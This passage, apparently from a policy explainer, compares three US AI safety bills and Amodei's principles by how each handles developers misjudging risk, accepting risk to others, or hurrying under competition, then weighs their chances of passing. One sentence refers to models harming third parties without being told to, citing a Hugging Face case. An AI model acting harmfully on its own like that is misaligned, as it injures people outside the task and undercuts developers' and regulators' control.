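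| Error | Amodei's principles | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company misjudges the risk | Risk assessments, outside tests, embedded evaluators | Checks by independent organisations | Checks by independent organisations; approval before release | Government evaluators inside the company; government safety standards |
| The company accepts a risk to others | Power to block; existing liability | Power to block | Power to refuse approval | Power to block; civil penalties; liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |
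| Competition makes the company hurry | Waiting period; limits on the pace of progress | No direct limit | No direct limit | Limits on the growth of capabilities or on the resources for developing them |

FRONTIER would do the least about misjudgement, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Independent organisations could tell a company that it was wrong, but unless it was blocked, the company would still decide how much risk was acceptable. The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September asked for the government to set the standards instead.

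MONITOR comes closest to putting the burden of proof on the developer, since a company would need approval to release an advanced model. That would correct an overconfident decision to release. But the requirement does less about models that a company keeps for its own research, which may become more common if releases get harder.

SAFE AI addresses the most errors. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, and they would work for the government, which would remove the temptation to please a client. But the government would need to attract enough of them. LawAI, a think tank, notes that FRONTIER's June predecessor authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI. That would pay about 250 people the $400,000 Anthropic offers for entry-level jobs, with nothing left for computing power.

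Amodei's principles are closer to SAFE AI than to the draft bill his own company circulated in October. They differ from SAFE AI most clearly on harm to third parties. Amodei would keep liability tied to a lack of reasonable care, a standard that rarely covers the decision to launch. SAFE AI would make developers liable when their models harm third parties without being told to, as happened to Hugging Face.

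None of these bills is close to becoming law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek he expected the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought Republicans might now be willing to cooperate. Of the three bills, only SAFE AI has a Republican sponsor.

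Even if SAFE AI passed in January, most of it would not take effect until the middle of 2028. The Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model. But officials can only act on dangers they know about, and the evaluators who might alert them would probably not have arrived yet.
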